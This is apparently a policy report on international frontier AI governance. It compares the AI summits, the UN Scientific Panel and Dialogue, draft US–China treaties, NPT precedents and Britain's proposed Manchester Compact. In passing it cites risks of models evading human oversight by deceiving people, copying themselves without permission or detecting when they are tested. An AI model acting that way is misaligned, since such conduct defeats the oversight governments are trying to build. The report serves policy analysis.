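At the AI Seoul Summit, ministers went further than leaders had at Bletchley. Their *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) described severe risks from models that could meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and from models that could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before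 the next summit. A treaty would need thresholds of this kind, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) called the summits a natural venue for agreeing on them.

The statement from that next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, contained no threshold. The official text of the AI Action Summit (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a later total of 64. In the statement's only three sentences on trust and safety, the signatories praised the earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments, and named one risk, to the integrity of information.

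China signed the Paris summit's statement, but the United States and Britain refused. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not properly address national security. According to *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to discuss opportunity and not safety.

Anne Bouverot, who headed the Paris summit, had earlier called for it to launch a World AI Organization to set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. The summit's statement contains no such plan. Its signatories instead reaffirmed their commitment to the Panel and the Dialogue, six months before the General Assembly created them.

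India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Press reports give different numbers for how many governments endorsed the declaration because more joined after it came out. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and organisations on 21 February. The official text of the AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund. The United States, China, Britain and Russia are all on the list.

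The signatories of the New Delhi Declaration agreed to very little that concerns frontier AI. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "risk" or "safety". Its section on security endorses "industry-led voluntary measures" and a shared collection of technical tools. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes two further promises by some developers, to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve tests of how well it works in different languages and cultures. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

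| Text | Governments that signed | United States | China | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evasion of human oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | Only a reference to the earlier summits |
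| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Yes | Yes | None |

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and Fabiola Gianotti, who directed the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is helping to shape it, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The organisers have set two priorities, prosperity for all and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced the dates at the first Dialogue and said Switzerland wanted to stress developing countries' participation, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

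The timing could help supporters of limits. The Geneva summit comes seven weeks after the second Dialogue and about three months before the session that will review the Compact. If one government blocked a proposal in the consultations on common understandings, others could still sign it in Geneva and take it to the General Assembly in September.

### The summits and the UN bodies, point by point

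*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes the results of the first three summits as "voluntary outcomes", and the fourth summit's results were also voluntary. Neither the summits nor the UN bodies have produced a binding rule, so they can only be compared on what they might contribute to one.

| Point | AI summits | The Panel and the Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| States that build frontier AI | The US and China both signed at Bletchley and New Delhi; China signed neither text in Seoul, and the US did not sign in Paris | China supports both bodies; the US voted against the Panel's members and sent a junior delegation to the Dialogue |
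| Companies that build it | Hosts invite them, and 16 made written promises in Seoul | They may attend and submit views, but have made no joint promise on frontier AI |
| Continuity | Each host runs its own summit and chooses the theme | A General Assembly resolution provides for a yearly report and meeting, with their future open at the Compact review |
| Severe risks | Central in 2023 and prominent in 2024; almost absent since | One part of a broad agenda, plus a Panel brief on loss of control |
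| Decision rule | Each government signs or stays out | The Co-Chairs write the summary; common understandings would probably need consensus |
| Specific commitments | Company safety frameworks; testing before release; work on thresholds | None on frontier AI so far |
| Follow-up | Good on frameworks, slow on testing, none visible on thresholds | Consultations on common understandings in 2027 |

The decision rule explains part of the difference in output. A summit host can publish a text without the support of every participant, as France did when the United States and Britain refused to sign. But a reluctant government can stay out with few consequences, and supporters of limits most need the signatures of the United States and China.

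In principle, the UN offers more continuity than the summits, because nobody has to volunteer to host the next Dialogue and a new American or French government cannot rename it. The summits are held roughly once a year, and that schedule worked as a deadline once. Ministers and companies at the Seoul summit gave themselves until the Paris summit to meet their commitments, and several companies published frameworks in time. After that, a new host with other interests took over, and the ministers had no common staff to remind them of their promises.

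### Two scientific reports with the same leader

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which has become the summits' most durable product. It overlaps with the Panel's work, and Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the Panel with Maria Ressa.

The second edition of the Safety Report came out in February 2026, five months before the Panel's preliminary report. More than 100 experts contributed, including a writing team of over 30 people. The lead writers were Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of the French institute Inria. Staff of Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and of Mila ran the secretariat. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated advisers, who could comment on drafts but not edit them. China nominated one, and the United States is not on the list. Two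 Americans sit on the UN Panel, but in a personal capacity, so the US government currently backs neither assessment.

The Panel covers the opportunities and risks of all non-military AI, while the Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report further to "emerging risks", those that arise with the most capable systems. Partly to complement the Panel, they dropped bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. The report still covers labour markets and human autonomy, so the division between the two is not clean.

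The two reports largely agree on the topics they share. Both describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments and warn that models can detect when they are being tested. Their figures for the pace of progress are also similar. According to the Safety Report, AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. At that rate, the length of task doubles at least every seven and a half months. The Panel put the doubling time at four to seven months.

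This agreement should only partly reassure governments, because the reports share a leader and rely on much of the same research, so the second is not an independent check on the first. A government that distrusts Bengio's views could dismiss both reports, and could also ask why the world needs two. The overlap has grown since September, when the Panel published its brief on loss of control, a subject the Safety Report also covers in a separate section.

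The Safety Report offers negotiators more technical depth on frontier AI than the Panel's report, but only the Panel has a mandate from the General Assembly and is open to requests from governments.

Neither report recommends policies. At a session in New Delhi, Bengio suggested adding a step between the scientific evidence and lawmakers' decisions, in which scientists would set out possible policies and their likely consequences without choosing one. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) reports that Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official who advised on the Safety Report, also saw a gap there. A document setting out policies in this way would suit a negotiation over limits well.

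### The case for a universal venue

Guterres argues that every country should have a say in how AI is governed, because AI will affect people everywhere but only a handful of countries and companies are building it.

In a chapter on why the UN "must lead", Camelli and de Mooij, of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, argue that rules made by small clubs will reflect the interests of the few who already have the technology. They cite figures from the UN's telecommunications agency which indicate that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, while more than 150 countries have none. They accept that the OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical standards, but they consider the UN the only place where governments can deal with sovereignty, fairness and safety together, with companies and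 civil society also taking part.

A country without frontier developers has a practical reason to want a say in how AI is governed. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, compared AI to aviation at the New Delhi session. She said Singapore does not build aircraft but has to care how others build and maintain them, because millions of people pass through its airport. A hospital in Nairobi that runs on an American model has much the same reason to care how that model is built and maintained.

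The evidence mostly supports the claim about participation. The 90 countries that signed in New Delhi are fewer than half of the UN's members. Only 12 of Africa's 54 countries signed, and Nigeria and South Africa did not. By comparison, 163 countries sent delegations to the first Dialogue. Small states can also lead at the UN, as El Salvador did when it co-chaired that meeting. At a summit, a small country may be able to sign only what the host and a few large states have already drafted.

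The claim that only the UN can combine safety with fairness is weaker than it was in 2024. At the New Delhi summit, governments discussed access to computing power, skills and security together, and the United States and China both endorsed the result. But a broad agenda did not lead to a bargain there or at the first Dialogue, because nobody at either meeting offered to accept restrictions in exchange for access.

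De Mooij acknowledges that universal participation can also make agreement harder, and thinks the months between the two Dialogues will determine whether broad participation leads to any common political understanding.

### The red lines deadline

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international prohibitions on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, with strong enforcement. Ressa announced it at the UN in September 2025, before she joined the Panel. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Bengio and several Nobel laureates. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley organised the appeal.

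In December 2025, 140 officials and experts met in London to take the idea further. They discussed five groups of risk, according to The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026):

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- lethal autonomous weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- AI that controls critical infrastructure on its own;
- manipulation of people on a large scale.

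The participants also proposed linking prohibitions to incident reports. If governments had agreed to ban AI agents from breaking into outside computers on their own, for example, reports of near misses could show that a developer was close to violating the ban. New kinds of incidents could show where another prohibition was needed. The participants preferred to work through existing international forums, and thought middle powers could play a particular role in building agreement between regions.

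Governments have not reached the agreement the signatories wanted. By early December 2026, the New Delhi summit, the first Dialogue, the Security Council meeting and the summit between Trump and Xi had all passed without one. Neither the Dialogue nor the summit series meets again before the deadline.

The campaigners had allowed 15 months for an agreement. A treaty by the end of 2026 was never likely, because the climate convention took 17 months to negotiate after the Assembly opened formal talks, and the Assembly has not opened formal talks on AI. A political declaration would have been possible in that time, since Britain obtained one at Bletchley within months of announcing the summit, but the campaigners also wanted enforcement, which a declaration cannot provide. They still had some effect on the debate, as Guterres and five civil society coalitions used the term "red lines" at the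 first Dialogue.

### The case for summits

Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) made the fullest case for the summits in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, published shortly before the Paris summit. They argued that no other forum dealt specifically with the most capable systems, that regular meetings kept pressure on participants, and that the presence of heads of state led companies to take safety more seriously. They also thought the summits strengthened the position of safety teams inside those companies. The paper is partly an insider account, since organisers of earlier summits contributed to the research and two of its authors worked at Google DeepMind.

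The summits have been faster. Six months after Bletchley, governments had an interim version of the Safety Report and written promises from 16 companies. At the UN, governments promised a Panel and a Dialogue in the Compact. The Panel's first report came 21 months later, and the Dialogue first met a few days after that. But the summits could move quickly more easily because their texts created no legal duties. Governments would negotiate for much longer if they had to accept inspections, whoever hosted the talks.

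Inviting companies also has an advantage, because a developer can change its testing policy in weeks, without waiting for its government to ratify anything. Several did so after Seoul. Velasco and colleagues add that the EU built on the summit commitments in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the AI Act. This is the best evidence that a voluntary promise at a summit can lead to law, but the EU's members had already decided to regulate AI. The United States and China have not turned the Seoul commitments into binding obligations to each other.

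Companies can also use their participation to keep rules weak. In Seoul they agreed to define intolerable risks themselves, taking advice from governments "as appropriate". Two years later the Panel found that developers were still defining these risks themselves.

The summits' ability to focus on one subject has proved fragile because each host chooses the subject. Britain could devote a whole summit to frontier AI, but France and India were equally free to choose something else. Velasco and colleagues had warned that later hosts might have less expertise in advanced AI safety. They recommended a small permanent staff, meetings between summits, and a planning group of the past, present and next hosts.

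### Have both drifted from safety to development?

The summits have moved away from safety, at least in their official texts. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* identifies an early sign in Seoul, where the hosts added innovation to the agenda, and describes Paris as the point at which action and opportunity displaced safety. The names changed too, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

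More governments signed as the texts moved away from severe risks, from 28 countries at Bletchley to 90 in New Delhi. The host, the American president and the guest list also changed over that period, so the trend does not show whether wide participation weakens a text. If it does, that would be bad news for a universal venue like the UN. The United States refused to sign in Paris even though the signatories there asked for almost nothing on frontier AI, so a weaker text does not always bring in more governments.

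Poorer countries had good reasons to put development on the agenda. The problem for binding limits is that it has replaced work on severe risks. Governments could have expanded the programme in Paris and still finished the thresholds they promised in Seoul.

Unlike the summits, the UN put development at the centre from the start, in the Compact and the 2025 resolution, and the governments that spoke at the first Dialogue mostly kept it there. Attention to severe risks increased in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, when the Panel published its brief on loss of control and France took frontier AI to the Security Council. That shift may not last, and it has not yet extended to the Dialogue, where governments will try to agree on common understandings.

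The summits could recover their original focus if the hosts adopted another proposal from Velasco and colleagues. A core group of countries with advanced AI and the leading developers would work on frontier AI at every summit, while each host would arrange a separate programme for a larger group of countries on the benefits of AI. The Swiss plans published in August 2026 mention no such core group. If Switzerland or a later host created one, its members would have to decide how much say to give the companies they might want to restrain, and whether to include China, which was absent from the testing session at Bletchley.

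## Could a few states agree on limits first and bring them to the UN later?

A few states could also negotiate a treaty on frontier AI and open it to others later. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which now has 191 parties, began with drafts by the United States and the Soviet Union. An AI treaty of this kind would probably have to begin with the United States and China. Other states would then decide whether to help enforce rules they had not written.

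### The case for starting small

The United States and China hold about nine tenths of the known computing power in the largest AI clusters, so an agreement between them would cover most of the largest training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty based on this fact. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. The draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a threshold that some models available in 2025 already exceeded, and requires approval for runs above 10²². An Executive Council would set policy, and at first its only members would be the United States and China, each with a veto.

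Smaller groups of states can often agree faster. If each government independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance that two governments would both accept it would be 98 per cent, but the chance that all 193 UN members would accept it would be only 14 per cent. This calculation overstates the advantage of small groups, because any useful group must include the United States and China, which are probably among the governments least likely to accept a limit on AI. Talks between two rivals can also be slow. Scher and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the nuclear arms treaty START I intermittently over nine years. The climate convention, which was open to every UN member, took 17 months, although it contained no caps.

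Verification is another reason to start with a few states, because it requires sharing secrets. Under the draft, a government would have to report a training run above the lower threshold before it began, and give inspectors supervised access to the code and data, which companies guard closely. American and Chinese inspectors would both be present at the data centre, and either could withhold approval. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on evading verification, so superficial checks would not be enough. Few governments would want to give that much access to 192 others.

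But a treaty can have many members without all of them seeing its inspectors' findings. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more than 170 member states, and its statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets. The agency still publishes regular reports on whether countries are complying. The need for secrecy is therefore a better argument for a small, trusted inspectorate than for a treaty with few members.

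### Why two countries might not be enough

Scher and colleagues don't think an agreement between only two states would work for long. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Other countries can host data centres if they can buy the chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty signed by China and the members of NATO but not by some other capable states. He notes that one developer has built a frontier data centre in about four months, and therefore recommends letting a party withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, so that it could stay ahead of an outsider that had started to build. This would reassure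 governments before they signed, but a single well-funded outsider could then cause the whole agreement to collapse.

More countries will matter to a limit over time. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to reach a given AI capability falls by about two-thirds each year. After four years, a developer would need about an eightieth of the original amount, so a government that hardly matters to a limit in 2027 could be essential to it by 2031. Scher and colleagues propose slowing this trend by restricting some research into better algorithms. Many scientists would find these restrictions harder to accept than a cap on computing power, and inspectors would find them harder to check.

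The supply of chips also depends on third parties. The Netherlands could stop exports of the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. Taiwan is not a UN member, so even a venue that includes every member state would leave out one of the most important participants. Taiwan could still take part through separate arrangements. It is not a party to the NPT, but it accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Tanner and colleagues report that it more recently endorsed the principles of the US-led Pax Silica group in a separate joint statement.

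### Would other countries see a cartel?

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could amend the terms for every party by agreeing between themselves, while other parties could only recommend changes. States that stayed out could not own or operate large clusters of AI chips, and parties would use export controls to keep chips from those states. If a state still pursued superintelligence, parties could respond with sanctions, cyber operations and, as a last resort, military strikes. The draft presents such attacks as self-defence under the UN Charter, but many international lawyers reject the use of force against a threat that is not yet imminent.

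The draft would stop American and Chinese companies too, so it is not simply a plan to keep other countries behind. But it would give two governments control over a technology that every country uses. Brazil and Indonesia, for example, would have to trust the United States and China to enforce the limit on themselves and to lift it for everyone at the same time.

Countries without a vote could weaken the limit without openly opposing it. Export controls depend on customs officers to inspect containers and on company registries to identify the real owner of a data centre. A government that considered the rules illegitimate could assign fewer people to this work, and smugglers would soon notice. Sanctions might force it to cooperate, but they would also strengthen the impression that the states behind the limit are a cartel.

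A small group does not automatically favour limits either. Tanner and colleagues report that the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, invited AI executives to their June 2026 meeting in France and discussed incident sharing, supply chains and infrastructure. The leaders' texts did not mention the G7's own voluntary reporting framework for AI developers.

### Which venues do recent proposals choose?

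| Proposal | Where it starts | Reason | How others come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | A coalition led by the US and China | They lead in AI, and fewer parties can change the rules faster | Access to AI infrastructure and security benefits; sanctions if necessary |
| Finke | NATO members and China | An assumption, chosen to test a treaty with capable states outside | Pressure from the first signatories |
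| Scher and Thiergart | The US and China | To work out how two rivals could check each other | The same methods could serve a wider agreement |
| Camelli and de Mooij | The UN | Governments can deal with sovereignty, fairness and safety together | All states take part from the start |
| Chatham House | Small coalitions linked through the Dialogue | To prevent gridlock | Other countries adopt the standards later |

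In this sample, the proposals with hard limits start with the United States and China, and those that start at the UN contain softer measures. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's draft UN treaty on dangerous AI is an exception. The pattern probably arises because writers who ask which developers would have to stop begin with two countries, while writers who ask who deserves a say begin with all 193 UN members.

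Finke also asks how a limit should end, which most proposals neglect. He examined earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none set out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. For AI, he recommends a fixed initial period. During that time a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development, and governments would relax the limit in stages as developers met them. This gives states outside the agreement another reason to want a vote, because they too would be in danger if two powers lifted the limit too early.

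### How two rivals drafted the non-proliferation treaty

The General Assembly took up the spread of nuclear weapons well before the superpowers had a joint text. In 1961 it unanimously adopted an Irish resolution that called for an international agreement. In 1965 it set out principles for one, including that the treaty should have no loopholes and should balance the obligations of nuclear and non-nuclear states.

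On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not agreed on it. Eight of the committee's members belonged to neither military alliance. Mexico, Italy and other members asked for changes, and the superpowers accepted several. For example, the first drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, but later drafts required the parties to negotiate on it. The superpowers also limited the treaty's initial term to 25 years.

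The superpowers filled in the inspection article in January 1968, and the draft went to the General Assembly in March. Delegates there strengthened the wording on access to civilian nuclear technology. On 12 June the Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, less than ten months after the identical drafts. The treaty entered into force in March 1970, after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states had ratified it. France and China, which also had nuclear weapons, joined only in 1992.

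States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return they obtained:

- a right to civilian nuclear energy, and a promise from other parties to share equipment, materials and knowledge;
- a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament;
- assurance that neighbours who joined would face the same inspections;
- a conference every five years at which they could hold the nuclear powers to account.

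The disarmament promise had no deadline, and many governments have complained for decades that the nuclear powers have not kept it.

The IAEA made it possible to check the promise not to build weapons. A government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors then measure it, install seals and cameras, and look for anything missing. The agency's board can report a violation to the Security Council. But inspectors could miss what a government didn't declare. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but states can choose whether to accept it.

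The NPT suggests that a small group can write a text that most of the world later accepts. But the General Assembly had set the terms before the superpowers wrote their drafts, and other states changed the text twice before the final vote. An AI process closer to the NPT's would begin with principles agreed at the UN. The United States and China would then negotiate a text and bring it to the UN while other states could still change it.

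### Where the comparison with AI fails

The NPT required the most from countries without nuclear weapons. Its two drafters kept theirs, which made agreement easier. A limit on frontier AI would have to restrain its drafters. If the United States and China copied the NPT too closely, they would continue to train the most capable models and forbid everyone else to do so. Fewer countries could then misuse such models, but the risk of losing control of an American or Chinese model would remain.

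Access to AI is also harder to separate from danger than access to nuclear power. A country can run a nuclear power station without having a bomb, but a frontier model's useful capabilities are often dangerous too. The closest nuclear equivalent is uranium enrichment, which can produce either reactor fuel or weapons material. Enrichment has caused some of the treaty's worst disputes, including the long conflict over Iran's programme.

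AI is harder to inspect than uranium, which inspectors can weigh and nobody can copy over the internet. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has also changed little, while the computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. But inspectors could start with chips, because a frontier training run currently needs thousands of specialised ones and a few companies make nearly all of them.

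Governments would also have to decide how much failure they could tolerate. Scher and colleagues note that the NPT is generally credited with limiting the number of nuclear states, although India, Pakistan and Israel acquired weapons without joining it and North Korea did so after leaving. They believe that one uncontrolled superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large-scale nuclear war. If they are right, an AI treaty with the NPT's record would be a disaster, and the harsh enforcement measures they propose are easier to understand. If the risk is lower or develops more gradually, the same record would be a considerable success, and governments would have less reason to threaten outsiders with force.

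### What could the Panel and the Dialogue contribute?

The Center on International Cooperation says AI governance is moving at three scales at once: coalitions of like-minded states, the US–China arrangement on incidents, and the UN's universal processes, where the other efforts "might eventually meet". The Panel and the Dialogue could help bring these efforts together in four ways, though their present mandates support some of these better than others.

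**Shared definitions.** A treaty that limits training has to define a training run. If it counted only the first stage of training, a developer could stop just below the threshold and then improve the model in a second stage. Scher and colleagues address this with a separate limit on later training. The Panel could compare such definitions under its present mandate, and governments could adopt some of them in the Dialogue's common understandings. That would let countries outside the small group influence the terms before the United States and China had settled them, much as the Assembly did in 1965. The definitions would not be binding, and neither body could work on definitions that concern military systems.

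**Published evidence for thresholds.** The draft treaty's technical body would test models that developers had trained within the limits, to learn how capable a model can become with a given amount of computation. But it would release detailed results only if its director thought releasing them could reduce the risk of human extinction, so other countries would have to take most of its conclusions on trust. If the small group agreed to publish more, the Panel could review the results and explain them to all governments. Its mandate allows this because published results count as existing research, but the Panel could not check the underlying data, since it has no right of access to models or laboratories.

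Finke considers letting an expert council decide when to relax a limit, but warns that governments might disagree with its view of the risks and see its decisions as a loss of sovereignty. The Panel avoids this problem because it cannot make recommendations. Governments could first set a condition for relaxing a limit, such as the development of a reliable method for detecting deception in AI systems. The Panel could then report whether researchers had met that condition and leave the decision to governments.

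The channel between the United States and China leaves out other countries that an AI incident may affect. A two-level reporting system could help, in which the two powers would keep sensitive technical details between themselves and every government would receive a short notice describing the type of system, the harm and the steps others should take. The Dialogue could discuss a common form for these notices, and governments could endorse it in the common understandings. Neither the Dialogue nor the Scientific Panel has a mandate to collect the reports, and the Dialogue meets only once a year, too rarely to respond to emergencies. The General Assembly would have to assign the work to an office with permanent staff and secure communications.

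**Access in exchange for limits.** Poorer countries would have something to offer, because a strict treaty would affect them too. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three standard AI servers at a university in Nairobi would exceed that threshold, and Kenya's government might reasonably ask for something in return for accepting monitoring.

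The paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes one version of the bargain, in which countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their rules on frontier AI. A more generous version would also give them subsidised computing power, or access to existing models for health, education and farming. Some of this help could come through what Chatham House calls "compute coalitions", in which countries pool their computers and expertise. Brazil's national AI plan, for example, supports joint research with Latin American and African partners. One shared regional data centre would also be easier to inspect than dozens of small ones.

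Countries may discuss both sides of this bargain at the Dialogue, since its themes include safe AI and access to high-performance computing. But the Dialogue has no chips or money to offer. The United States controls exports of the most advanced chips, so it would have to make the most valuable offer. The parties would also have to define access carefully. The NPT gave its members a broad right to civilian nuclear energy, and they have argued ever since about what that right includes. An AI treaty could avoid some of these arguments by distinguishing a right to use AI systems from a right to train ever larger ones.

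### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to reach an agreement in a forum larger than a US–China deal but much smaller than the UN. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

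- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham told members of parliament that these guardrails were the start of a conversation. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he added that the independent experts could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs". This is the closest the plan comes to verification. The first guardrail resembles China's call for "controllability", and either would become a limit if governments made it law. But Burnham has so far named no threshold, prohibition or penalty, and has asked companies to cooperate voluntarily.

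The G20 has some advantages as a venue, since its members include the United States, China, India, Japan and the Republic of Korea, and the EU represents the Netherlands. Taiwan is again missing. Britain also has useful connections. Chatham House points to Britain's research on AI safety, its membership of Pax Silica, and its contacts with Washington, Beijing and the Commonwealth. India might be sympathetic, since Prime Minister Narendra Modi had already asked the G20 for a global compact with human oversight and "safety-by-design", according to Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*.

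Burnham hopes to repeat what Gordon Brown did after the 2008 financial crisis, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report on a Politico analysis. Brown hosted the G20 in London in 2009. Its members set up the Financial Stability Board and supported stricter bank capital rules, which national authorities then wrote into domestic law. G20 declarations are not treaties, so the Manchester summit is unlikely to create a binding limit directly. Leaders could still agree on a common standard for frontier AI, and each government could make it compulsory at home. However, a future government could repeal it without breaking any international obligation.

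The main obstacle is again the United States. Before a G20 ministerial meeting in September 2026, a White House official said Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, 2026). Members then backed an approach that relies on existing regulators, although they still disagreed about oversight and safety (TechRepublic, *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*, 2026). China and Russia also supported it (The Star, *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, 2026). Later that month, Burnham promoted global AI rules at the UN, an idea Trump rejects (Stan, *'Rise to this moment'*, 2026).

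Burnham may be able to work within the September accord by using national bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, instead of a new international agency. He told MPs that he had chosen the word "guardrails" because Trump uses it. His position would be stronger if Britain already required independent checks by law, because other leaders could otherwise ask why they should go first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation.

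The G20 leaders will meet in Manchester in November 2027 (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). The General Assembly session that includes the Compact review will have opened two months earlier and will have most of a year left. If the leaders agreed on a standard, Britain could bring it to the Assembly during that session and invite other states to amend or endorse it. The first test of this approach is whether the AI Security Institute publishes details of possible international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026, as it has promised.
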